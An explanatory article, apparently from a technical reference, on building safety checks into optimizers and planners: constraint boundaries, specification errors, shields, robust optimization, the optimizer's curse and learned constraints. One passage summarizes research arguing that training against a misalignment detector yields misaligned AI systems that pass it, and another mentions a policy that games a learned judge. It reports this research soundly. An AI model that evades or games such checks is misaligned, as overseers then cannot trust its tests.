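# Safety Checks Built into the Optimizer: Constraint Boundaries, Specification Errors and Defense in Depth

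## What does it mean to build a safety check into an optimizer?

An optimizer is any process that searches or trains for the plan or policy that scores highest on an objective. A plan is a sequence of actions worked out in advance, and an optimizer that chooses plans is called a planner. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation as it arises. Route-finding software is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure that adjusts a robot's or language model's behavior to earn more reward. The highest-scoring plan may not be safe, so engineers add a safety check. They can leave the optimizer unrestricted and use a separate check to veto bad plans, or they can write the safety rule into the optimization as a constraint or penalty, so that the search itself avoids what the rule forbids.

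A hospital robot delivers medicine, and its objective is a short delivery time. Its engineers also want it to hurt nobody, but no computer can evaluate that directly, so as a substitute they require every point on the route to be at least one meter from every person the sensors detect. This requirement is a safety predicate, which is a rule, formula or learned model that sorts plans or states into safe and unsafe. The specified safe set contains everything the predicate accepts, while the true safe set contains everything that is actually safe. The two sets overlap but differ, because one meter is enough beside a nurse at a desk but too little beside a child about to run.

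Any difference between them is a specification error, whether it comes from a badly chosen distance, a person hidden behind a trolley, or a position estimate half a second old. Some errors only waste time, because the predicate rejects a safe route. The dangerous kind is a false acceptance, where the predicate accepts an unsafe plan. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a compact notation for this in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. A plan x is truly safe when h(x) ≤ 0, the predicate accepts it when ĥ(x) ≤ 0, and the residual s = h − ĥ measures how far the predicate errs toward leniency. Suppose the child needs 1.5 meters, the predicate requires only 1, and the route passes at 1.1. The predicate accepts the route because ĥ = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, but the route is unsafe because h = 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, so the residual is 0.5.

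### Where the check can sit

Engineers can connect the same predicate to the same planner in several ways, which differ in how much information about the check reaches the optimizer.

The simplest safety check is applied once, to the finished plan. The planner produces a route, the check accepts or rejects it, and rejected routes are discarded or sent to a human. The planner gets no feedback from the check, so it searches exactly as it would without one.

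When a check rejects a plan, many systems report the rejection to the planner and ask for another plan. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), an inspector examines the task, an image of the scene and the proposed actions before the robot moves. If it finds a fault, it revises the list of constraints, removing unsuitable ones and adding missing ones, and sends the new list to the planner, which gives the planner more information than a rejection alone. After three failed inspections, the system uses a safety fallback. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks earlier, using a formal verifier to label candidate plans while the planner is still partway through generating one. Its guarantee is relative to the task specification that engineers supply, so the verifier will not catch an error in that specification.

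A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces it if it is classified as unsafe. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three mechanisms: masking, which restricts the choice to safe actions beforehand; replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one; and projection, which substitutes the closest safe action. What the optimizer learns depends mostly on when the filter is switched on. A policy trained with the filter running adapts to where the overrides begin, even if it is never given the rule, whereas adding a filter to a finished policy leaves the policy itself unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) described both a shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions and a shield that overwrites unsafe choices afterward, and either can run during training.

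When a safety predicate is a constraint inside the optimization, the planner considers only plans that satisfy it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the same set of safe states can serve as a constraint in the control problem or as the basis of a filter that only checks proposed actions. The two designs give the planner very different access to the same rule. A planner that has the rule as a constraint can evaluate it at every candidate, often together with its slope, and can locate the boundary to many decimal places.

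A penalty reduces the policy's reward each time the policy fails the safety check during training. The policy learns habits that avoid the penalty, but the check itself may be absent once the robot is in service. Penalties discourage violations without forbidding them. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained controllers with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each safety violation. The larger penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it.

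A check is built in if its verdicts feed back into the optimizer's search or training, and held out if they never do. The constraint and the penalty are clearly built in, as is a filter that runs during training. A replanning loop is also built in, although it looks like an outside veto, because every informative rejection moves the next proposal toward something the check will accept.

### Why engineers build checks in

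One reason to build a safety check into an optimizer is to avoid wasted effort. If a planner generates proposals without regard to the check, and a fraction p of them would pass, it needs 1/p attempts on average. When only one route in fifty through a crowded corridor keeps the required distance from people, the planner makes an average of fifty plans for each delivery. A planner that has the rule as a constraint can produce a passing route on its first attempt.

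Performance also improves, sometimes by a lot, when the shield is active during learning. Brorholt and colleagues tested this on a cruise control, which has to follow the car in front as closely as possible without crashing. When they added the shield after training, it intervened 13.5 times and the controller's cost was 11,371. When the shield was already active during learning, the cost fell 39% to 6,912. Adding the shield late but choosing the replacement actions more cleverly recovered only about 5%, because the shield was still interrupting a strategy learned without it.

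A safety filter can also cause deadlock. Suppose the hospital robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar and its controller steers straight for the goal. At the pillar's edge the filter cancels the forward motion, the controller issues the same command again, and the robot stands still, safe but unable to reach its goal. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) studied such stuck points for filters that use control barrier functions, formulas that limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Some stuck points are stable, so a robot passing nearby drifts in and stays. The original controller had three stable stuck points on a course with several obstacles. The researchers then tuned the controller and the filter's settings together, on simulated runs with the filter active. Afterward every remaining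 stuck point was unstable, and all the sampled runs reached the goal without leaving the safe set. Jin and colleagues warn of a related problem, oscillation at the edge of the safe region. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), the usual fix for deadlock is a navigation layer that steers the planner away from the places where it happens, which again means giving the planner information about the check.

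*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed under a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes if and only if an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Such a filter has no specification error, so the optimizer has nothing to exploit. The theorem answers the complaint that filters ruin performance, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained with a filter that is slightly wrong.

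### Two properties in the word "independent"

People who ask for an independent check usually want it to be held out from the optimization and to have errors unrelated to those of the other checks. A check can have either property without the other.

Suppose the hospital robot's final check is held out, meaning it never feeds back into planning, but it reads people's positions from the same camera software as the planner. If the software lags, the planner and the check both place the child where she stood a moment ago and accept the route. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the stale position estimate as an example of one fault that undermines both planning and filtering.

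In the reverse case, a check has its own data and sensors, but someone then uses it as a training signal. Gao and colleagues advise against evaluating the final policy with a learned judge that has served as a training reward, because training may have exploited the judge's errors. In their example, a robot makes a cup look clean without cleaning it. They recommend using a different judge, other sensors or a sample of human labels for the final evaluation.

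*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, uses a numerical example to show the value of keeping a check out of training. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which only 10% produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only after training, discards every system that fails and draws a new idea each time, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Retrying doesn't lower that probability, because each attempt is a new draw, and it takes about five or six training runs on average to get a pass. The result changes if the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training itself. The post assumes that any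 misaligned system that fails is a small adjustment away from a misaligned system that passes. Training then probably makes that adjustment, and a system that passes has only the original 10% chance of being aligned.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a judgment about how training behaves, as the post concedes. Holding the test out also helps less under harsher assumptions. If 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass, it yields about 2%. One commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying new ones helps less than the calculation implies. A longer reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean division between training signals and tests. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and that some of them are more useful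 in training than as held-out tests. The developer's choice of what to leave out then determines how well alignment can be measured afterward and how much retraining will cost.

By the same arithmetic, if a system also passes a second held-out test of equal quality whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, the probability that it is aligned rises from 50% to 90%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 50%, however carefully the developer keeps both tests out of training. In what follows, an independent check is one that is held out and whose errors are unrelated to those of the other checks.

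### The claim in three links

The case against relying on a built-in check is a chain of three statements:

1. The optimizer's choices gather at the boundary of the specified safe set.
2. The predicate's errors lie where the choices gather.
3. Without an independent check, nothing catches the result.

The chain needs all three, and each can fail.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* is an early account of how an optimizer's solutions gather at the boundary of a constraint. The article describes attempts to repair an AI's behavior by forbidding one bad plan at a time. If an AI that maximizes human happiness is forbidden to administer heroin, its search is likely to turn up another drug with much the same effect. The article expects this only when the optimizer selects plans by their consequences and the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near-substitutes. A ban on the center square in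 tic-tac-toe works because a person can check that no other square does the same job. Solutions also don't gather at the boundary when safety and the objective don't compete, as in an empty corridor, where the fastest route goes nowhere near anybody. In one experiment by Thind and colleagues, on two chemical-plant problems, the learned constraint was active at 64% and 70% of the chosen solutions, and in the remaining third or so the optimizer stopped short of the boundary. An active constraint holds with no slack, so relaxing it would usually allow a better score.

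An optimizer can safely go right up to a constraint boundary if the boundary is in the right place or on the cautious side of it. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated robot's planner with different kinds of faulty information. Errors in the estimated distance to the constraints made the robot overcautious, and it stalled short of its goal in front of unsafe regions that did not exist. Errors in the model of the robot's motion were dangerous because the planner chose a safe arc, but the robot clipped the obstacle while following it.

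Thind and colleagues found harmful errors in a learned constraint. They tightened the constraint by a margin for error large enough to cover about 90% of randomly drawn points, but coverage fell as low as 17% at the points the optimizer chose. They also compared the chosen points with others equally close to the boundary that the optimizer had not chosen. In almost every run, the chosen points did worse, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Closeness to the boundary cannot explain this gap. The objective was pulling solutions toward parts of the boundary where the learned constraint was too lenient, which is why gathering at the boundary and error need separate links.

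An independent check can stop an optimizer's errors from leading to harmful actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves this for irreversible actions by robots whose planner is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. A check at the moment of execution blocks any irreversible action whose preconditions are not true. The proof assumes nothing about how the planner arrived at its plan, so invented facts and false reports of completed work cannot get such an action past the check. The proof does assume that the robot's measurements are correct. If a sensor reports a latch as closed when it is open, both the planner and the check can make errors because they rely on the same reading.

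## Why do optimal plans sit at the edge of what is allowed?

If every constraint on a plan has some slack, the optimizer can change the plan slightly in any direction. If any of those changes improves the score, the plan is not yet optimal. The search therefore continues until no small change helps, or until constraints block every change that would. Suppose a patient is standing on the hospital robot's direct line to the ward, so the robot has to go around her. Passing closer to her shortens the detour, so the fastest permitted route passes her at exactly the one-meter minimum.

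### Corners and multipliers

The effect is easiest to see in a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. With two variables, each constraint cuts the plane along a straight line, and the permitted plans form a polygon. The objective rises at a constant rate in one direction, so from any interior point the optimizer can move that way until it reaches an edge. One way along the edge is usually uphill, so the optimizer can move that way to a corner, where a second constraint stops it. If the edge is level, all its points are equally good, including the corners. With n variables, a corner is a point where at least n constraints are active, although many of them may be trivial, such as a rule that a quantity cannot be negative.

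The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this picture to curved objectives and curved constraints. Suppose the optimizer minimizes a cost f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each constraint i. Under mild technical assumptions, every local optimum comes with a number λᵢ for each constraint, its multiplier, such that:

- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, so the plan is permitted;
- λᵢ ≥ 0;
- λᵢ gᵢ(x) = 0, so a constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero;
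- ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, where ∇ stands for the vector of slopes.

The last condition is that, at the optimum, the active constraints exactly cancel any remaining pull from the objective. If no constraint is active, the objective's slope must be zero.

A multiplier is also the gain per unit of relaxing its constraint. Suppose engineers loosen constraint i from gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 to gᵢ(x) ≤ ε, and the optimum shifts by a small step dx. The objective f changes by ∇f · dx, which equals −Σ λⱼ ∇gⱼ · dx by the balance condition. Because gᵢ rises by ε and the other active constraints stay at zero, f falls by λᵢε. If the multiplier on the robot's distance rule is 4 seconds per meter, reducing the required distance by 10 centimeters saves about 0.4 seconds.

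An error that loosens the rule can have the same effect as relaxing it deliberately. If a faulty sensor overstates every distance by 10 centimeters, the optimizer plans as though the required distance were 10 centimeters shorter, and the robot arrives 0.4 seconds sooner. The multiplier therefore measures the optimizer's gain in both cases.

None of this applies when the optimum lies in the interior. Suppose the robot's objective is to save battery power, and it uses the least energy at 1.2 meters per second. A speed limit of 2 meters per second then doesn't affect the plan. Its multiplier is zero, and an error of half a meter per second in the limit wouldn't matter. If the engineers lower the limit to 1 meter per second, it becomes active and its exact value matters. An optimizer may also leave some slack because it has few options or stops early. A planner choosing among five fixed corridors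 will rarely find one that passes people at exactly one meter, and a planner that tries only a handful of routes will usually return one that leaves extra room.

Deb, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability-Based Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, write that in engineering design the optimum usually lies on one constraint surface or where several meet. They add that it will often be infeasible, meaning it violates a constraint, once the design variables or parameters are uncertain.

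### A production plan with no slack

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), a book on how to plan when the data are uncertain, gives a small example of a company that makes two drugs from an active agent, which it extracts from raw materials. A kilogram of material I costs $100 and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, while a kilogram of material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. The company has a budget of $100,000 and limited labor, equipment and storage.

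The optimal plan is to buy 438.8 kilograms of material II and make 17,552 packs of the first drug, for a profit of $8,820. With four variables, a corner needs four active constraints. Two are active here because the plan spends the whole budget and the drugs contain all of the agent the company buys, which is the most they can contain. The other two are rules against negative quantities, active because the plan includes none of material I and none of the second drug. A thousand packs cost $5,697.50 to make and sell for $6,200, so one more dollar of budget would add about 8.8 cents of profit, which is the budget's multiplier. An extra hour of labor would add nothing, because the plan uses only about 1,580 of the 2,000 hours available.

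Now suppose the agent content of material II is equally likely to be 2% higher or 2% lower than expected. When it is low, the company doesn't have enough agent for 17,552 packs, so the plan is infeasible half the time. The company can make 2% fewer packs, but it has already paid for the raw material, so its profit falls by more than a fifth, to about $6,900. The average profit over good and bad batches is about 11% below the original figure.

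This risk added only $48 to the calculated profit. The agent costs $9,995 per gram from material II and $10,000 per gram from material I. A plan that used only material I would have had a calculated profit of $8,772, but material I's content varies by only 0.5%, a quarter as much as material II's. The optimizer did not account for this difference because the variation appears in neither the objective nor the constraints.

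Robust optimization puts it there. The planner first chooses an uncertainty set U, which contains all the values of the data that the plan must withstand. If the original problem is to minimize c·x + d subject to Ax ≤ b, its robust counterpart is the problem

minimize over x: the largest value of c·x + d for any data in U, subject to Ax ≤ b for all data in U.

Protecting a single constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b against errors of up to σⱼ in each coefficient aⱼ amounts to adding a margin of σ₁|x₁| + … + σₙ|xₙ| to the left side. The margin is larger for plans that give large values to variables with uncertain coefficients. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, developed the method for constraints that must hold whatever the data turn out to be. For example, a chemical plant cannot use more of a component than the previous stage produced.

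In the drug example, the robust counterpart uses the lowest possible content for each material. The solution switches entirely to material I, which lowers the calculated profit by 6%.

| | Original plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 438.8 kg of material II | 877.7 kg of material I |
| Output | 17,552 packs | 17,467 packs |
| Profit at the listed agent content | $8,820 | $8,295 |
| Profit at the lowest agent content | about $6,900 | $8,295 |

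The robust plan is also at a corner, but of a smaller set. It needs exactly as much agent as material I would contain in the worst batch the company allowed for. If the agent content can fall by 1% instead of 0.5%, this plan fails too. The uncertainty set is part of the specification, and the company can get it wrong like any other part.

### How often and how badly

The drug plan failed half the time because its constraint had no slack. Suppose a constraint a·x ≤ b is active at the chosen plan x*, so that a·x* = b. Let the true coefficients be a + εξ, where ξ is a random error symmetric around zero and ε sets its scale. The true left side is then b + εξ·x*. Whatever the size of ε, the term εξ·x* is as likely to be positive as negative, so the chance of a violation is one half, or slightly less if the errors sometimes cancel exactly. Measuring the coefficients ten times more accurately makes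 the violations ten times smaller but no less frequent.

With some slack, greater accuracy does reduce the frequency of violations. If the constraint has slack t and the error in its left side is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of a violation is Φ(−t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 50% with no slack, 16% with a slack of one standard deviation, 2.3% with two and 0.13% with three. Deb and colleagues use the same formula to design for a chosen reliability, measuring the distance to the constraint in standard deviations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust linear Optimization*, a section of the manual for the MOSEK optimization software, gives a more cautious bound. For normal errors and some kinds of bounded error, a margin of Ω standard deviations keeps the chance of violation below 0.5·exp(−Ω²/2). This bound is one half with no margin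 and one in a million with a margin of 5.13 standard deviations.

A plan is more likely to fail when several constraints are active. If k constraints are active and their errors are symmetric and independent, each holds with probability one half, so the plan violates at least one with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is 75% for two constraints, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. Only active constraints with uncertain data count toward k. The drug plan has four active constraints, but the uncertain agent content affects only one of them, so k is 1.

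The formula also assumes that the errors in the constraints are independent. If a single error shifts every constraint in the same direction, they all hold or all fail together, and the chance of a violation stays at one half. The chance is higher when an error that loosens one constraint tightens another. For example, if the robot drives between two people through a gap that leaves exactly one meter on each side, any sideways error brings it too close to one of them, so a violation is practically certain.

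How badly a plan violates a constraint depends on the size of the quantities involved. One constraint in PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables, requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, that sum is the difference between one term of about 104,958 and seven others that total about 104,935. An error of 0.1% in the seven terms can change the sum by about 105, more than four times the required value. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint in half of them, as the symmetry argument predicts. The violations averaged 125% of the required value, and in 18% of the draws the violation exceeded 150%.

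PILOT4 belongs to NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs, some from real applications, that researchers use to test optimization software. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) solved 90 of these programs with their listed data, then changed the uncertain coefficients slightly and checked whether each solution still satisfied the constraints. They counted a coefficient such as 8.598819 as uncertain because it probably describes a physical process or device, and nobody is likely to know it to seven digits. They treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact.

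Random changes of 0.01% produced violations of more than 50% in 13 of the programs. In six of those the violations exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 they reached 210,000%. The original study covered 90 programs, though some later accounts, including a chapter of the 2009 book, give the total as 94.

The count of 13 measures the severity of violations and is little guide to how often optimal plans violate their constraints. Many of the other 77 solutions may also have failed about half the time, by amounts too small to matter. The study does show that tiny errors can ruin an optimal solution in a substantial minority of problems. In *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also report that solutions robust to errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

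The same paper gives an example in which the specification omits some forces entirely. The task was to design a truss, a framework of thin bars, that would be as stiff as possible under a single load, using a fixed weight of material. The optimal truss was stiff under that load, but a badly placed force only 1% as large made it yield 17 times as much. The designers then added small stray forces to the specification and solved the robust counterpart. The new truss was only 0.24% less stiff under the main load and stayed almost as stiff under every load in the enlarged set. The original specification included only one load, so using some of the fixed weight for bars that helped only under other loads could not make the truss stiffer under that load.

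### The optimizer's curse

The figure of one half assumes that the error is independent of the choice of plan. That is true of the drug company's batches, whose content varies after the company has chosen a plan. But errors in estimates are already present when the search begins, and they influence which plan it selects.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzed this effect for estimates of value. Suppose a decision maker compares three options that are all worth zero, using unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The average disappointment grows with the number of equal options, to about 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

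The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then usually chosen. In a *Correction* to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated an expected disappointment of 0.54 when each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and 0.07 when the steps are three standard deviations. The original paper gave these figures as 0.22 and zero, so the effect fades more slowly than it reported.

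Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what is typical for options of its kind, and to adjust noisy estimates more. In the example with three worthless options, someone who knew that such options are always worth zero would adjust every estimate to zero and expect no disappointment. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article that the blogger co-wrote, published a year later, both use this kind of Bayesian analysis. The remedy is hard to apply because the decision maker has to know roughly how the true values are distributed.

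The argument about value also applies to danger. Suppose the hospital robot can take any of three routes past a patient, and its software estimates a clearance of 1 meter on each. The true clearances are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 meters, so the estimates are correct on average. Routes that pass closer are shorter, so the three take 66, 63 and 60 seconds respectively. All three estimates satisfy the distance rule, so the planner picks the 60-second route, the only one that is actually too close. Although the software has no general tendency to underestimate danger, the planner picks a route where it did, because dangerous routes are faster and the planner accepts them only when the software misses the danger.

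This can push the chance of a violation well above one half, even with a single active constraint. Suppose k candidate plans all appear to lie exactly on the boundary, their errors are independent and symmetric, and the objective always favors the plan that is actually most dangerous. The chosen plan is then safe only if all k errors are on the cautious side, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. With three candidates, the chance of a violation is 87.5%. This is an extreme case, and if the score is unrelated to the errors, the chance stays at one half. Learned constraints can fall between the two, as in the chemical-plant experiments by Thind and colleagues, where the points the optimizer chose did worse than other points equally close to the boundary.

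A longer search makes the problem worse, even if the check stays the same. If a plan exceeds the true danger limit by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the check has a 16% chance of wrongly accepting it. If the optimizer examines 20 such plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. The optimizer will then choose an unsafe plan if it scores better than the safe ones, and plans that skip a demanding precaution often do.

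### Inferring constraints from good plans

Some robotics researchers use the connection between good plans and boundaries to discover unwritten constraints. They watch an expert perform a task and work out what the expert was avoiding. If someone crosses a room in a curve when a straight line would be shorter, an observer can guess that there is an obstacle on the inside of the curve.

In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use the KKT conditions to make this inference. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal for a known cost, such as path length, so the balance condition must hold at every point along it. Where the known cost and the known constraints cannot balance by themselves, an unknown constraint must be making up the difference. Such a point lies on the unknown boundary, and the direction of that difference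 gives the boundary's orientation there. From many such points, the algorithm builds a statistical model of the whole constraint, including how uncertain the model is in each region.

The method would learn nothing if good demonstrations stayed well away from the boundary, so its success is evidence that they often reach it. But an expert moving between two points with nothing in the way has no reason to go near an obstacle, and the resulting path contains no boundary points for the algorithm to use. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the algorithm choose each new demonstration's start and goal so that the best path between them is likely to touch the boundary where the model is most uncertain. In simulations and on a real robot arm, this recovered the unknown constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

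## Where are the errors in a safety check?

An optimizer that stops at the boundary of the specified safe set does harm only if the predicate is too lenient at that point. There are at least four kinds of specification error, and they differ in where the false acceptances lie:

- With a misplaced threshold, the predicate measures the right quantity but has the wrong cutoff.
- With an omitted hazard, the predicate has no term for a danger that exists.
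- A learned predicate can be accurate near its training data and wrong elsewhere.
- A planner with a wrong model of what actions lead to can apply a perfect predicate to outcomes that will not happen.

### How deep each error goes

The hospital robot's one-meter rule has a misplaced threshold. If a child needs 1.5 meters, the predicate wrongly accepts every route that passes between 1 and 1.5 meters from her. These routes form a band along the boundary of the true safe set. The optimizer chooses a route at the far edge of the band, because the fastest accepted route passes her at exactly 1 meter. The second link of the claim holds here, since the errors lie where the optimizer's choices gather. But no accepted route comes more than half a meter too close, and adding a half-meter margin to the rule removes the error completely.

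The other three kinds of error aren't limited in this way. Suppose the corridor also has an open stairwell, but the engineers wrote no rule about stairs. The shortest route goes over the top step, with the nearest person five meters away. The distance rule has four meters of slack, so raising the required distance from 1 meter to 2 wouldn't change the route. The robot falls down the stairs without coming near the boundary of the specified safe set. An omitted hazard can therefore cause an accident even when the first link of the claim fails.

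Engineers often omit a hazard because they can't easily write it as a formula. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. Sometimes the danger depends entirely on context. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes HazardArena, a benchmark of paired scenes with the same objects, layout and required action, where the context makes the action unsafe in only one scene of each pair. Bringing a hospital patient a glass of water, for example, is usually safe, but not if she is about to have surgery and must not drink. A predicate that uses only positions and distances accepts both deliveries, and no change to its thresholds would separate them.

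A calculation illustrates the third kind of error. The robot brakes at 0.5 meters per second squared, so from a speed of v meters per second it needs v² meters to stop. The engineers don't know this formula, so they measure the stopping distance at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 meter per second and fit a straight line, 1.5v − 0.52. Between those speeds, the line underestimates the distance by at most 2 centimeters. When the robot has 2.5 meters of clear floor in front of a closed door, the planner uses the line to find the highest speed from which the robot could still stop. It gets 2 meters per second, but from that speed the robot needs 4 meters. Adding a margin of 10 centimeters, five times the worst underestimate in the measured range, lowers the speed only to 1.95 meters per second, and the robot still needs 3.8 meters.

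For the fourth kind of error, suppose the planner works out a straight route that passes a patient at 1 meter after ten meters of driving. A worn wheel pulls the robot 5 degrees toward her, so by the time it reaches her it is 87 centimeters off course and passes her at 13 centimeters. The predicate's result was correct for the planned route, but the robot didn't follow that route. The deviation grows with distance, so a margin large enough for a short plan is too small for a long one, unless the robot measures its position and replans on the way.

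Many robots now plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the world model may predict a clear path. The planner may then choose that path, and a delay in execution can leave too little time to stop.

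### When a trained model is the constraint

Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, define constraint learning as using a machine learning model in place of part of an optimization problem. This is useful when there are data but no known formula. Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog (2021), in *Optimization with Constraint Learning*, describe the World Food Programme's task of choosing the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs and is palatable. Nutrition is a simple sum, but palatability has no formula, so a model learns it from baskets already scored for palatability. Their second example is radiotherapy, where the planner tries to control a tumor while keeping the risk of complications in each healthy organ below a limit. The standard formulas for that risk use population-wide estimates, but patients respond very differently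 to the same treatment.

After a network has been trained to match the data, constraint learning holds its parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs to find the best plan that the network accepts. Fang and Serra recommend networks in which each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The solver represents each neuron with a yes-or-no variable for whether that sum is positive, and the rest of the network is linear. The solver can then search the entire network, including any region where it is wrong. Zhu and Burer (2024) report in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* that other researchers have used such a reformulation to measure how well networks withstand inputs chosen to fool them.

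Zhu and Burer define two errors at the plan x that the optimizer returns. With h for the true requirement and ĥ for the learned one, as before:

- the function-value error is |ĥ(x) − h(x)|, the distance between the prediction and the truth;
- the feasibility error is max{0, h(x)}, the amount by which the plan violates the true requirement.

If the robot passes 1.1 meters from a child who needs 1.5 meters of clearance, the function-value error is 0.5 and the feasibility error is 0.4. If the child needed only 0.5 meters, the function-value error would still be 0.5, but the feasibility error would be zero because the predicate would be too strict.

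Fang and Serra measured a network's error at the point an optimizer picks. They trained 1,900 networks to predict a company's revenue from its advertising budget, using an invented revenue function so that they could check the answers. The optimizer then chose the budget with the highest predicted revenue. The networks usually overestimated revenue at the chosen budget, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. Larger networks with surplus connections removed overestimated it by less. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary test data also tended to produce better budgets, but the relationship was imperfect, with a correlation of about 0.79 in magnitude.

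### Keeping the optimizer near the data

Zhu and Burer's *Overcoming the Optimizer's Curse* (2024) reports that optimizing over large networks often produces unrealistic decisions, far from the data. A validity domain is an extra constraint that keeps the solution close to the training data, where the model is more likely to be right. The paper compares several kinds. The simplest is a box, which keeps each variable within its range in the data. The convex hull is tighter, as it contains only weighted averages of the data points. Zhu and Burer's own version, the extended hull, requires the plan and its predictions together to be a weighted average of recorded plans and their outcomes. This can exclude a plan with ordinary inputs if the model's prediction for it is out of line with the data.

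In 37,800 experiments on seven standard test functions, the learned model served as the objective. When the training data covered the whole region evenly, the extended hull's median function-value error was between 9% and 102% of the box's, depending on the function. When the data clustered around the true optimum, the range was 6% to 68%. The extended hull did better than the ordinary hull in just over 55% of the experiments.

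Two smaller tests used learned models in constraints. In the first, the optimizer had to stay inside a ball of radius 1 in five or ten dimensions, and a network learned the distance from the center from 1,000 noisy samples. In the second, a company set the prices of two products without letting total demand exceed a cap. The table gives median errors relative to those of the box.

| Test | Validity domain | Feasibility error | Error in the optimal value |
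|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 5 dimensions | Convex hull | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| | Extended hull | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| Ball, 10 dimensions | Convex hull | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Extended hull | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| Pricing | Convex hull | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| | Extended hull | 0.11 | 10.82 |

The ordinary hull hardly helped in the pricing test, because the 1,000 sampled prices covered nearly the whole permitted range and the hull excluded almost nothing. The model was wrong even near its own data, since Zhu and Burer had fitted a quadratic curve to a demand function of a different shape. Staying near the data cannot correct that kind of error. The extended hull removed most of the violation, but its solution was much further from the true optimal value. Its perfect score in the ball tests is also less impressive than it looks, because Zhu and Burer built that hull only from samples recorded as feasible, and any average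 of points inside a ball is also inside the ball. When they included the infeasible samples as well, the error in five dimensions rose from zero to 8% of the box's error.

Zhu and Burer also applied the method to real data on avocado sales in eight regions of the United States. With no validity domain, the optimizer raised the price to the $2.00 limit in seven of the eight regions, far from most of the recorded prices, and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The box reduced the prediction to $39.5 million, the ordinary hull to $38.0 million and the extended hull to $32.5 million. Average revenue in a comparable week was $31.1 million. Nobody knows what profit these prices would have earned, but the predicted profit was higher when the optimizer was allowed to move further from the data.

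Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, argue that fitting a single model to the whole region puts effort into accuracy in places the optimizer never visits. Their method fits a simple model to the data nearest the current plan, moves to the best plan within the hull of those data that the model predicts to be safe, then fits a new model there and repeats. In an example with two variables, the first three plans violated the true constraint by 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020. The third plan is still unsafe, but a small margin would make it safe. The method needs existing data near the solution because it cannot collect more. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) instead offers formal guarantees for learned constraints.

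### When the predicted outcome is wrong

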